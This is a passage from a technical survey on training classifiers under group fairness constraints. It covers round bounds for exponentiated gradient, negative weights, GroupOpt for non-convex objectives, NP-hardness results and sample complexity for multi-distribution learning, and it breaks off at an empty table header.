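A high cap can also make the method slow. With M = 21 and two limits, both multipliers start at 7, so the method begins with c2 and approaches the even mix from the other side. With ν = 0.025 and the theoretical step size, about 0.0095 in this example, λ_B takes about 9,800 rounds to fall from 7 to 0.2.

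### How many rounds are enough

Agarwal and colleagues bound the amount that either player can still gain after t rounds by

M × ln(m + 1) / (ηt) + ηρ²M

where m is the number of limits and ρ is the largest amount by which any classifier can miss a limit, in either direction. More rounds shrink the first term, and a smaller step size shrinks the second but enlarges the first. The best compromise brings the total down to ν after at most 4ρ²M² ln(m + 1)/ν² rounds.

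The next table compares the bounds for four groups and an error of 0.05 in both the objective and any limits. For exponentiated gradient, this requires ν = 0.025 and M = 21.

| Method | Bound on the number of rounds | Four groups, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | ln K / (2ε²) | 277 |
| Relaxed minimax | (1/ε² + 2K)² / (4ε²) | 16.6 million |
| Exponentiated gradient, with one ceiling per group | 4M² ln(K + 1) / ν² | 4.5 million |

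Minimax needs so much less computation because only the relative sizes of its weights matter. With limits, the regulator must be able to set multipliers as large as about 1/ε, here 20, to keep the excess below ε, and a wider range of multipliers takes longer to search. Halving ε multiplies the bound by four for minimax, by about 16 for exponentiated gradient and by about 64 for the relaxed method.

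Some of the difference between the last two rows is an artefact of the proofs. The relaxed bound assumes a step size of 1/√t in round t, regardless of the range of the multipliers. Steps seven times as long would reduce the result of the same calculation to about 1.3 million.

All these figures are worst cases. For two groups and an error of 0.01, the relaxed bound is about 250 billion rounds, but the run worked by hand came within 0.01 of the limit after 20 rounds. That run used a constant step size, which the theorem does not cover. With steps of 1/√t, the method would have returned c1 for the first seven rounds instead of the first four.

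The number of limits matters much less for exponentiated gradient than for the other methods. Going from 10 limits to 1,000 multiplies its bound by only 2.9, because the bound depends on that number only through a logarithm. The relaxed bound grows with the square of the number of groups once that number is large, and Alabi's bound grows with the fourth power.

Every bound also assumes that the weighted-loss minimiser finds the true minimum. Linear regression does, because squared error is convex. No efficient routine does so in general for the error rate, the share of wrong decisions. Diana and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute, the log-loss of logistic regression, both to train the classifier and to update the multipliers. Their guarantee then holds for the log-loss, and they call the method a principled heuristic for the error rate. A classifier that gives everyone a probability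 of one half has an error rate of 0.5 but a log-loss of 0.69, so a limit of 0.35 on the error rate is not equivalent to a limit of 0.35 on the log-loss.

### Parity limits create negative weights

By the levelling-down argument, exact equality in the example requires a negative weight on A. The game can produce one because a limit on the difference between the groups' losses adds weight to one group and removes it from the other. With a multiplier λ on the gap ℓ_B − ℓ_A, the weights are 0.8 − λ on A and 0.2 + λ on B, so A's weight is negative once λ exceeds 0.8. The equal-loss classifier c3 ties with c2 in weighted loss only at λ = 1.47, where the weights are −0.67 and 1.67.

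For yes-or-no decisions, negative weights don't cause a computational problem, because rewarding a mistake on an example is the same as reversing its label and giving it a positive weight. Agarwal and colleagues convert every parity limit into a penalty for approving and a penalty for refusing each person, then use the decision with the lower penalty as that person's label in training.

Suppose women and men are each half of the applicants, and the limit requires each group's approval rate to match the overall rate. If men's rate is too high and the multiplier on men's limit is λ, their formula adds λ to the cost of approving a man and subtracts λ from the cost of approving a woman. With λ = 0.1:

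- Approving a man who would repay costs 0.1 and refusing him costs 1, so his example keeps the label "approve" but its weight drops to 0.9.
- Approving a woman who would repay costs −0.1 and refusing her costs 1, so her example's weight rises to 1.1.

With λ = 1.5, the penalty for approving the man is 1.5, and the penalty for refusing him is still 1. His training label therefore changes to "refuse", with weight 0.5, although he would repay. Similarly, the label of a woman who would default changes to "approve".

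Negative weights can't be handled this way with squared error. If an example has weight −1 and a true value of 10, predicting 1,000 scores −980,100, and a more extreme prediction scores even lower. There is no minimum, and a sum that includes such terms need not be convex. For this reason, Diana and colleagues could compare minimax with equal errors under linear regression only on the Seoul bicycle rental data, where the weights happened to stay positive. For classification under an equality limit, they used a paired regression classifier, which fits one linear regression to the cost of each label and then picks the label with the lower predicted cost. Negative costs are not a problem here because the regressions predict the costs instead of using them as weights.

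### Fewer training runs

Each round of the game trains a new classifier, which can take hours. The method also uses very little of the information each round produces. By round 5 of the run by hand, it has found both c1 and c2, but it needs many more rounds to approach the right proportions by averaging. A linear program, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under linear limits, would find the even mix immediately from the loss vectors of c1 and c2.

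*Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (Goh, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) gives an early method for training under several limits, such as finding at least 90% of the positive cases in each of 50 countries. It searches for the multipliers with cutting planes to keep the number of training runs down. Training at fixed multipliers returns a classifier whose score changes linearly with the multipliers. At any multipliers, the best achievable score is never above the score of a classifier already found, so each training run rules out part of the search space.

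In the invented example, with the multiplier on B's limit as the only unknown, the search takes three runs:

1. Training at λ = 0 returns c1, whose score is 0.16 + 0.05λ. The line rises, so the search tries the highest multiplier it allows, say 1.
2. Training at λ = 1 returns c2, whose score is 0.18 − 0.05λ. The two lines cross at λ = 0.2, where both equal 0.17.
3. Training at λ = 0.2 finds nothing that scores below 0.17, so the search stops.

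With more limits, the lines become planes in a space with one dimension per limit, however many settings the classifier has. Goh and colleagues then keep a single trained model, so they do not get the exact answer that a mixture of models would give.

Column generation, an older technique from operations research, solves the same problem by working from the mixture to the multipliers. It keeps a short list of classifiers, finds their best mixture with a linear program, gets the multipliers from the solution, and trains one more classifier at those multipliers. It repeats these steps until the new classifier does not improve the mixture. Starting from c2 alone, it would add c1 next and then find the even mix. *CG4AI* (2026) develops column generation into a framework for training AI models under constraints.

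If there are very few limits, the decision-maker can try a grid of multipliers. Agarwal and colleagues show that demographic parity between two groups requires searching along only one line. A grid search gives one ordinary classifier instead of a lottery over several, but that classifier may not meet the limit. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds. Trying ten values per dimension would take 1,000 training runs for demographic parity and 1,000,000 for equalised odds.

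### Curved objectives and more than two classes

Many objectives are not weighted sums of the group losses. The G-mean loss, for instance, is 1 minus the geometric mean of the accuracies on the classes. With accuracies of 0.9 on the common class and 0.4 on the rare one, the loss is 1 − √0.36 = 0.4. A classifier that always predicts the common class has the worst possible loss, 1, even if it makes few mistakes overall.

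Tavker, Ramaswamy and Narasimhan (2020), in *Consistent Plug-in Classifiers for Complex Objectives and Constraints*, handle convex objectives and limits of this kind by tracking two points. One stays in the achievable set and the other in the set of vectors that obey the limits. In each round, each point moves a little towards the best corner of its set, and a penalty on the distance between them pulls them together. Only the first point needs data. To move it, they train a model of each class's probability once, then in each round recompute only which class has the lowest expected loss for each case, which takes much less computation than retraining.

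Their method needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², against 1/ε³ for an earlier method of Narasimhan's. At ε = 0.05, that is 400 rounds against 8,000, before constants. The number of quantities it tracks depends on the number of classes and groups, not directly on the number of limits. But the guarantee requires a smooth objective and a classifier that meets the limits with some room to spare, and its accuracy depends on how good the probability model is. If the limits concern separate groups, the resulting rule also uses each person's group to decide, which the law may forbid.

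Exponentiated gradient was originally for two classes. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends it to any number of classes and to several fairness definitions at once. Its version of demographic parity requires every group to have the same chance of receiving each class, so nobody has to choose a favourable outcome. With two groups, this takes four inequalities per class, or 20 for five classes, and each inequality gets its own multiplier. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of inequalities.

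In each round, every example gets one number per class that combines the loss from a mistake with the current charges. The example's training label is the class with the highest positive number, or the true label if no number is positive. Its weight is the largest absolute value among its numbers. With two classes, this is equivalent to Agarwal and colleagues' rule.

With three classes, reducing each example to a single class and a weight loses information. An example with the numbers 0.6, 0.5 and −1 becomes an example of the first class with weight 1. Training then treats the second and third classes as equally bad, although 0.5 is nearly as good as 0.6. The paper's theorem allows for imperfect training by adding the training routine's error τ to the final error, and this simplification may make τ large.

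Boubekraoui and colleagues also combine demographic parity and equalised odds in one set of limits. The two conflict when base rates differ, so whether the result is useful depends on the tolerances.

### Neural networks

Training a neural network differs from the game in two ways. The software takes thousands of small steps, each based on a small batch of examples, instead of finding the best reply to each set of multipliers. The decision-maker also usually wants one network, because a mixture of 100 networks requires storing all 100.

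The batches make it hard to tell whether the limits are met. If a group has 1% of the cases, 37% of random batches of 100 contain none of its members, and most of the others contain only one or two. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) reviews recent algorithms for this setting. Most of them assume that the group losses can be computed exactly. Of those that allow estimates from batches, only three accept limits stated as inequalities, and only one of these accepts functions with kinks, such as those of common networks. The review concludes that no algorithm yet has a guarantee for the general problem.

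One of the three, the Stochastic Ghost method, solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss without worsening the violation too much. It loosens the limits just enough for that small problem to have a solution.

Many developers add a penalty to the loss, commonly one proportional to the square of the violation. Unlike the penalty in Alabi's lemma, this one is almost zero near the limit, so the optimum always breaks a limit that affects the solution. In the invented example, a penalty of s times the squared excess leaves B over the limit by 0.1/s, which is 0.01 for s = 10. The developer must also guess the strength of the penalty. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) compares its method with two penalty baselines, one with the smallest strength that satisfied the limits in cross-validation (repeated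 tests on held-out data) and one with a much larger strength. The method adds a final layer that adjusts the network's outputs to satisfy the limits, and trains the network through that layer.

Kliachkin and colleagues favour explicit limits, partly because a developer can state one number per requirement and know what it means. A penalty's strength has no such meaning, and the right value changes with the dataset.

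Raising the multipliers during training keeps this advantage, but makes training alternate between classifiers again. *CG4AI* summarises theoretical work showing that networks with many more parameters than the task requires can nearly meet the limits and nearly reach the best loss in individual rounds, without averaging. Other researchers change the game so that the classifier from the last round is usable.

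Extragradient methods dampen the cycling by making both players look ahead. Each works out where the next step would lead, measures the slopes there, and then uses those slopes to take the real step from the original position. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) develops versions that do not require a hand-picked step size. It compares several methods, some with guarantees for the last round, on Diana and colleagues' minimax objective, using artificial data and a smooth convex loss. The comparison includes methods whether or not their assumptions hold for this problem.

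*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the penalty for exceeding a limit. The penalty for an excess x is λx + sx², where λ is the multiplier and s sets the strength of the squared term. When the classifier is far enough inside the limit, the penalty is constant.

If the decision-maker may use only single classifiers in the example, ordinary multipliers can single out c2, the best one within the limit, only by going above the balance point of 0.2, where it ties with c1. With λ = 0 and s = 10, the augmented score is 0.16 + 10 × 0.05² = 0.185 for c1 and 0.18 for c2. c2 now has the lower score, which equals its true average loss, so the duality gap of 0.01 is closed. Boero and colleagues prove that the gap closes in general under mild conditions, even when the problem is not convex.

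The squared term also helps if the family contains single models between c1 and c2. A model there that exceeds the limit by x has an average loss of 0.17 − 0.2x, so its augmented score is 0.17 + (λ − 0.2)x + sx². At λ = 0.2, every model on the line has the same ordinary score, but the augmented score is lowest only at the limit. Even at λ = 0, with s = 10, the model with the lowest augmented score exceeds the limit by only 0.01.

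In a test on the COMPAS data, Boero and colleagues limited how much a network's predictions could change with a defendant's recorded race or gender. The multipliers fluctuated much less with the augmented method than with the ordinary one. Switching the gender changed 7.6% of predictions for the ordinary method's last network and 1.5% for the augmented method's. A random draw from the ordinary method's rounds did about as well as the augmented method's last network, as the theory of the game would suggest, but it requires keeping many networks.

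The square of a group's average loss isn't a sum over examples, so an ordinary weighted-loss minimiser can't handle the squared term, and the developer has to change the training procedure. The proof that the last network is good also requires each round to come ever closer to the lowest possible score, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

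## What if the objective has local minima that mislead the search?

The guarantees for the penalty method and for the game between learner and regulator hold only if f and g are convex. Without convexity, a downhill search can get stuck at a local minimum, a loss vector that is better than every achievable vector near it but worse than some achievable vector farther away.

### A loan objective with a misleading minimum

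Alabi and colleagues give the example of a bank that must not approve anyone who would default. Among the rules that obey this, the bank minimises

f = error rate + (women's share of approvals − men's share of approvals)²

As in their illustration, suppose that women and men who would repay or default each make up a quarter of the applicants. If the bank approves a fraction m of the men who would repay and a fraction w of the women who would, then

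f = (2 − m − w) / 4 + ((m − w) / (m + w))²

Now take an invented bank with a lenient rule, a strict rule and the option of refusing everyone.

| Rule | m | w | Error rate | Men's share of approvals | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.200 | 75% | 0.450 |
| Even mix of lenient and strict | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.306 | 71% | 0.482 |
| Strict | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.413 | 57% | 0.433 |

The strict rule has the lowest f, but f rises at first as we move from the lenient rule to the strict one. Mixing the lenient rule with a rule that refuses everyone also raises f, because it adds errors and leaves the shares unchanged. The lenient rule is therefore a local minimum.

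A method that turns the slopes of f into training weights gets stuck at the lenient rule. The slopes there give a weight of −0.17 to men's false negative rate and 1.5 to women's. Under those weights, the lenient rule has the lowest weighted loss of the three, so minimising the weighted loss returns it again.

The bank probably should not want the global minimum. The strict rule refuses creditworthy women and creditworthy men more often, so choosing it would be levelling down, and the negative weight on men is a sign of this. A better search would not fix the problem, because the objective itself ranks the wrong rule first.

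### How GroupOpt works

Alabi and colleagues avoid local minima with an algorithm called GroupOpt, which never moves downhill on f. It lists possible loss vectors from best to worst and tests each one until it finds one that some mixture of classifiers can nearly reach. For a permitted error of ε in the objective, the steps are:

1. Set β = ε/5 and lay a grid over the cube of loss vectors, with a spacing of β/√K.
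2. Sort the grid points by f, lowest first.
3. Take the next grid point r as the target, and start a list with any classifier.
4. Average the loss vectors of the classifiers on the list and subtract r. Use the differences as group weights, train a classifier with them, and add it to the list. Repeat this for T rounds, where T = (25K/ε²) × ln(25K/ε²).
5. If the average is within 3β of r, stop and return a random draw from the list. Otherwise go back to step 3.

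Step 4 gives a large weight to a group whose loss is far above its target, so the next classifier tends to lower that loss. The table below shows this for classifiers c1, c2 and c3 of the invented example, with targets of 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B, which no mixture can reach together.

| Round | Average losses so far | Weights (average − target) | Next classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.100, 0.400) | (0, 0.100) | c2 |
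| 2 | (0.125, 0.350) | (0.025, 0.050) | c2 |
| 3 | (0.133, 0.333) | (0.033, 0.033) | c2 |
| 4 | (0.138, 0.325) | (0.038, 0.025) | c2 |
| 5 | (0.140, 0.320) | (0.040, 0.020) | c1 and c2 tie |

By round 5, the average is the achievable vector closest to the target, 0.045 away. If ε = 0.1, the threshold 3β is 0.06, so GroupOpt accepts the target. If ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.03, so GroupOpt moves on to the next grid point.

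When a group's average loss is below its target, its weight is negative, and some training routines can't handle negative weights. If the objective f never falls when a group's loss rises, GroupOpt can use a weight of zero instead. The average-loss and minimax objectives meet this condition, but the loan objective doesn't.

### Why the first reachable point is good enough

The proof has two parts. The first shows that step 4 gets as close to the target as possible. Let d_t be the distance between the average and r after t rounds, and let D be the distance from r to the nearest achievable vector. The new classifier in round t moves the average by a fraction 1/t. Under the current weights, it does at least as well as the nearest achievable vector would, and this leads to

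d_t² ≤ (1 − 1/t) × d_{t−1}² + D²/t + K/t²

Multiplying by t and adding up the rounds gives

d_T² ≤ D² + K × (1 + ln T) / T

The last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. Small errors in training add a little to the bound.

Let ℓ* be the best achievable loss vector and f* its value. The grid of targets is fine enough to have a point r* within β/2 of ℓ*. At r*, the bound on d_T² is at most 7β², so the average is within about 2.65β of r*. This is below the 3β threshold even with small errors in measuring the losses, so GroupOpt stops at r* if it has not stopped earlier.

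Because of the sorting, the accepted target r has f(r) ≤ f(r*). If f is 1-Lipschitz, f(r*) is at most f* + β/2, and the returned mixture, which is about 3β from r, has an objective value at most about 3β above f(r). That value is therefore below f* + 5β = f* + ε.

The argument never uses the shape of f beyond its limited steepness. It does need the achievable set to be convex, which randomising guarantees.

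### Flipping labels to get negative weights

Agarwal and colleagues reverse labels to handle the negative weights that parity limits produce. Alabi and colleagues use a randomised version that works even with a learner that doesn't accept weights. They scale the weights so that each example's weight s lies between −1 and 1, then keep the example's label with probability (1 + s)/2 and reverse it otherwise.

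Let e be 1 if the classifier is wrong about the true label and 0 if it is right. Its expected error on the new label is

(1 + s)/2 × e + (1 − s)/2 × (1 − e) = s × e + (1 − s)/2

The last term is the same for every classifier, so the classifier with the fewest errors on the new labels has the lowest weighted loss on the old ones.

At the bank's lenient rule, the scaled weights are −0.1 for men who would repay and 0.9 for women who would repay. These women keep the label "approve" with probability 0.95 and these men with probability 0.45, so more than half of the creditworthy men have the label "refuse" in training.

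The method changes only the labels, so it can be used with learners whose guarantees hold only for particular distributions of features. But it makes the labels noisy. When a weight is near zero, the label is almost random, and the learner has to find a faint pattern in the noisy labels. For the loan problem with ε = 0.1, the proof requires a learner whose error rate on these labels is within 0.000025 of the best possible.

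### What GroupOpt costs

The grid has about (5/ε)^K × K^(K/2) points, and each may need T training runs. With ε = 0.1, the worst case is:

| Groups | Grid points | Rounds per point | Training runs | Time at one second per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 43,000 | 2 × 10⁸ | 7 years |
| 4 | 100 million | 92,000 | 9 × 10¹² | 290,000 years |

If the bank has to control false positives and false negatives for both sexes, it has four groups. By comparison, Tavker and colleagues found that their method for convex problems satisfied its constraint on the training data of five fairness datasets, often within 100 calls to its training routine.

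Steep objectives need even more training runs. If f is L-Lipschitz with L above 1, GroupOpt has to run on f/L with a tolerance of ε/L. A tenfold increase in L therefore multiplies the number of training runs by more than 10^(K+2), which is 10,000 for two groups. A large penalty makes the objective steep, so using one to impose a limit takes many runs. If g is 1-Lipschitz, deleting every grid point where g exceeds β/2 takes fewer. The point r* remains in the grid, and the result exceeds the limit by less than ε.

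GroupOpt is best understood as a theorem about how hard the problem is. For a fixed number of groups, the number of training runs grows only as a power of 1/ε. So if minimising a weighted loss is feasible, minimising any Lipschitz function of a few group losses is feasible too, at least in theory. The 2018 paper has no experiments.

GroupOpt also repeats much of its work, because it restarts training for each target even though the achievable set stays the same. With two groups, the decision-maker can instead train once for each of 100 evenly spaced weight directions, including those with negative weights, and join the resulting loss vectors into a polygon. If the training is exact, no achievable vector lies more than about 0.022 outside the polygon. The decision-maker can then find the lowest f inside the polygon without further training. But the number of directions still grows exponentially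 with the number of groups.

### Ratios such as precision and F1

Many non-convex objectives contain a ratio whose denominator depends on the classifier. One such ratio is precision (also called PPV), which here is the share of approved applicants who would repay. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the true positive rate). The 2018 paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall" in its formulas, but this doesn't affect the F1 score.

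Like the loan objective, precision jumps next to the rule that refuses everyone. When the bank approves only one applicant, precision is 1 if that person would repay and 0 otherwise. Alabi and colleagues suggest replacing the ratio's denominator d with max(d, δ), as an alternative to adding a constant to the error counts. If d is the share of applicants whom the bank approves and δ = 0.01, this affects only rules that approve fewer than 1% of applicants. A smaller δ affects fewer rules but makes f steeper, so GroupOpt needs more training runs.

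F1 falls smoothly to 0 as the false negative rate rises to 1. Alabi and colleagues write that F1 also jumps there, but only their formula breaks down at that point. With TP, FP and FN as the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The denominator is never smaller than the number of actual positives, the people who would repay, so F1 has no jump. It can still be very steep. If 1% of cases are positive and the classifier finds them all, raising the false positive rate from 0 to 1% lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67.

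A single ratio of this kind doesn't need a grid. Let n₁ be the number of people who would repay. A classifier has an F1 of at least 1 − γ exactly when

(1 − γ) × FP + (1 + γ) × FN ≤ 2γ × n₁

The left side is a weighted loss, so one training run shows whether any classifier can reach that F1. The decision-maker can then halve the range of γ repeatedly and find the best F1 to within 0.001 in ten runs. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) proves that this bisection works for any ratio of two weighted sums if the denominator is always positive.

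They tested it on five multiclass datasets, using a version of F1 that pools all classes except a default one. On a forest cover dataset, 1 − F1 was 0.403, compared with 0.548 for a classifier built for accuracy. On the other four datasets, the gain was small or zero.

The bisection adjusts the outputs of a probability model trained only once. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, object to methods that estimate probabilities and then search for a cut-off. They give an example with linear classifiers where the best dividing line for an F-measure has a very different direction from the line that standard training finds, so moving the cut-off doesn't correct the direction. Their method trains directly on the weighted loss.

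Bisection doesn't cover the loan objective, which adds a squared difference of ratios to the error rate. But the difficulty comes from a single number, the gap between the shares of approvals. A gap of at most θ means that

m − w ≤ θ(m + w) and w − m ≤ θ(m + w)

and both conditions are linear in the error rates. The bank can minimise the error rate under this limit for θ = 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, using the methods for convex problems. It then adds θ² to each result and picks the lowest total. In the invented example, this takes 21 convex problems and gives 0.434 at θ = 0.15, against a true minimum of 0.433. Alabi and colleagues suggest the same device for the Gini coefficient.

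### Many groups

The computation GroupOpt needs grows exponentially with the number of groups, and no method for arbitrary objectives is likely to avoid this. Suppose a classifier can treat each group separately, so that every vector in the cube is achievable and minimising a weighted loss is trivial. Choose some pairs of groups, and let f be minus the sum of (ℓ_i − ℓ_j)² over those pairs. f reaches its lowest value with every loss at 0 or 1, so minimising it means splitting the groups into two sets that separate as many of the chosen pairs as possible. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for a large class of problems that have none known. A method for arbitrary objectives has to handle this f, even though no decision-maker would want it.

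More sensible goals can also become hard as the number of groups grows. *Fair for All* (2020) limits how much worse a classifier may do on each group than the best classifier for that group alone. The limit applies to the difference between two losses, and such a difference need not be convex. With a few groups, the decision-maker can first train each group's best classifier, which turns the limits into ordinary ceilings on loss. In the invented example, the best losses are 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B, so a permitted shortfall of 0.05 gives ceilings of 0.15 and 0.35. *Fair for All* protects every group that a linear rule can define, and there are too many of these to train a best classifier for each.

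Researchers have recently proved several neighbouring problems NP-hard:

- *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) looks for a classifier that fits the training data and agrees, within each group, with some rule from a simple family. This is NP-hard even if the list of groups is short enough to go through and finding the best simple rule is easy.
- *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) considers scoring formulas that select k candidates from a pool. With many protected groups, finding a fair formula is NP-hard even if the score depends on only two attributes.
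- *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that choosing a group and a classifier together can be NP-hard even when choosing either one alone is fast. Alternating between the two choices, the obvious shortcut, finds only a local optimum.

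## How much data does each group need for the limits to hold on new cases?

The methods above measure group losses on a sample of past cases, but the decision-maker cares about losses on future cases. A classifier can meet a limit on the sample and exceed it on new cases, and this risk is greatest for small groups.

### How a lucky sample lets a bad classifier through

Suppose c1's loss of 0.40 on B is its true loss, meaning its loss over all the cases B will ever supply. The decision-maker sets a limit of 0.35 and tests c1 on 100 members of B. c1 makes 40 errors on average, but in about 18% of samples it makes 35 or fewer and passes. c2, with a true loss of 0.30, fails the same test in about 12% of samples. With 10,000 members of B, both mistakes almost never happen.

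Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin for any classifier that the decision-maker chose before seeing the sample. With a probability of at least 95%, the loss on n cases is within

√(ln 40 / (2n))

of the true loss. This is 0.014 for 10,000 cases and 0.14 for 100. A sample loss of 0.35 on 100 cases is therefore compatible with a true loss anywhere between 0.21 and 0.49, so the sample barely tests the limit. The inequality is a little cautious, but the usual normal approximation still gives a margin of 0.09.

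Training makes the problem worse because it picks the classifier after seeing the sample. If ten classifiers all have a true loss of 0.40 on B and err independently, the chance that at least one passes on 100 cases is 86%. A training routine that searches for classifiers within the limit will select one that passed by chance. Real families contain far more than ten classifiers, although their errors overlap.

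### Why the smallest group decides

A bound in *Minimax Group Fairness* allows for this search. Diana and colleagues prove that, for each group k, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the family satisfies

|loss on the sample − true loss| ≤ C × √((ln(1/δ) + d ln n_k) / n_k)

Here n_k is the number of cases from group k, C is a constant that the theorem does not specify, and d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. For linear rules, d is 3 with two features and 100 with 99 features. The bound also covers a randomised classifier, because its loss is an average of the losses of the classifiers it mixes.

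With d = 3 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.055 for 10,000 cases and 0.41 for 100. The only sample size in it is the group's own, so more data on A does not tighten the margin for B. The error in the largest of the group losses is at most the largest error for any one group, usually the smallest group.

The decision-maker can avoid the extra margin due to the search by testing the finished classifier once on cases not used in training. Hoeffding's margin then applies, whatever the value of d. If c2 has a sample loss of 0.30, confirming that it meets the limit of 0.35 requires a margin of at most 0.05, which takes about 740 members of B. If B were 1% of the population, a random sample would need about 74,000 people to include that many.

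### Sharing one classifier between groups

Collecting cases group by group requires far fewer cases than enlarging a random sample. In multi-distribution learning, the field that studies how to do this, the learner can request examples from any of k groups and must return a classifier whose largest group loss is within ε of the lowest achievable value. The simplest plan is to treat each group as a separate learning problem, which requires on the order of dk/ε² examples.

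Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) showed in *On-Demand Sampling* that the groups can share most of the examples needed. Their method plays the game between learner and regulator with fresh examples instead of a fixed dataset. In each round, it picks a group at random according to the current weights and uses one example from that group to improve the classifier. It updates the weights using one example from each of the k groups, and can reuse those k examples for several rounds to keep the total down. For a family of N classifiers, the method needs about (ln N + k ln k)/ε² examples, whereas drawing one large batch in advance takes about k ln N/ε². The groups therefore share the examples used to learn the classifier, and each extra group adds only about 1/ε² examples, roughly the number needed to measure one group's loss to within ε.

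For infinite families of classifiers, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) showed that (d + k)/ε² samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently proved nearly the same bound, but its algorithm takes exponential time. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) then tightened the bound for problems where the minimax value, ν, is small.

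The table compares these results for 10 groups, d = 100 and ε = 0.05. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between the rows are meaningful.

| Method | Examples needed | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Each group separately | dk / ε² | 400,000 |
| Shared classifier, sampling on demand | (d + k) / ε² | 44,000 |
| The same, with ν = 0.05 | (d + k)(ε + ν) / ε² | 4,400 |
| The same, when a perfect classifier exists | (d + k) / ε | 2,200 |

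Perfect classifiers are rare because labels are noisy. With a single group, noise need not cost much. If the family contains the best possible rule and each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, the learner still needs only about d/ε examples. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, asked whether several groups that share the same best rule can also learn this cheaply. They cannot. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, any method needs at least about

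d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε)

The second term is the number of examples needed to check that the classifier is nearly optimal for each group. For each group, the learner must either measure the classifier's loss to within ε, which takes 1/ε² examples, or learn the best rule from that group alone, which takes d/ε. With ε = 0.01 in the case above, the total is about 110,000 examples. Learning each group separately would take about 100,000, so sharing data across groups saves nothing. Without noise, the total would be 11,000.

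### How often the decision-maker must go back for more data

Sampling on demand can mean asking for one example at a time, which is impractical for a hospital network, for example. But collecting everything in one round wastes examples, because nobody knows beforehand which groups are hard.

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, illustrate the trade-off with a problem that has a perfect classifier. Suppose that one of 100 groups needs 1,000 examples, ten groups need 100 each and the other 89 need 10 each. The learner doesn't know which are which. With three rounds, it can:

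- draw 10 examples from every group, 1,000 in all, and set aside the 89 groups it has now learned;
- draw 100 from each of the remaining 11, which adds 1,100;
- draw 1,000 from the last one.

This takes 3,100 examples. A learner with one round must draw 1,000 examples from every group, or 100,000 in all. A learner with two rounds has to skip a step and needs at least 10,000 in all.

When no classifier is perfect, the paper shows that about √k rounds are enough to reach the best known total, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier methods for infinite families needed more rounds as ε shrank. In one case the number grew like 1/ε², which is 400 for ε = 0.05.

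For two groups and linear models with a fixed total sample size, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* recommends splitting the sample so that one more example from either group would reduce the weighted error by the same amount. If each group's weighted error is a group-specific constant divided by its sample size, its share should be proportional to the square root of its constant. A group whose constant is four times the other's then gets twice as many examples.

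### The guarantees cover the lottery

Multi-distribution methods return randomised classifiers, and their guarantee no longer holds if a decision-maker draws one classifier and keeps it. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an extreme example with k classifiers, where classifier i is always wrong on group i and always right on the other groups. An even mixture of them has a loss of 1/k on every group, but any single classifier drawn from it has a loss of 1 on one group.

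Zhang and colleagues prove that learning a single classifier from the original family again takes on the order of dk/ε² examples in the worst case. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao's method can also return a single classifier using the smaller number of examples, but its largest group loss may be as high as 2ν + ε. In the invented example ν is 0.30, so the guarantee would be no better than 0.60.

A single rule from outside the family might do better, such as one that combines several trained classifiers. Larsen and colleagues show that finding one is computationally hard in general, even for a learner who knows the groups' distributions exactly. The difficulty arises when people with the same features have different chances of each label depending on their group, as with rich and poor borrowers who often changed address. If those chances are the same in every group, an efficient conversion to a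 single rule exists, and it needs only about k/ε² more examples.

### Networks that fit every group

This kind of theory gives little information about large neural networks, which can memorise their training data. A network that labels every training case correctly has a training loss of nearly 0 on every group. It satisfies any ceiling and minimises any weighted loss, so changing the group weights has almost no effect on it.

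Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this problem for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the largest group loss. They used three datasets in which a misleading clue usually agrees with the true label:

- Waterbirds has photographs of water birds and land birds, mostly on a matching background. Its smallest group, water birds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training cases.
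- CelebA has photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Its smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of 162,770 cases.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negations such as "never" are common in the contradictions. The smallest group, pairs where the second sentence follows and contains a negation, has 1,521 of 206,175 cases.

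The table shows accuracy on new cases, in per cent. "Worst" is the accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Training | Dataset | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst |
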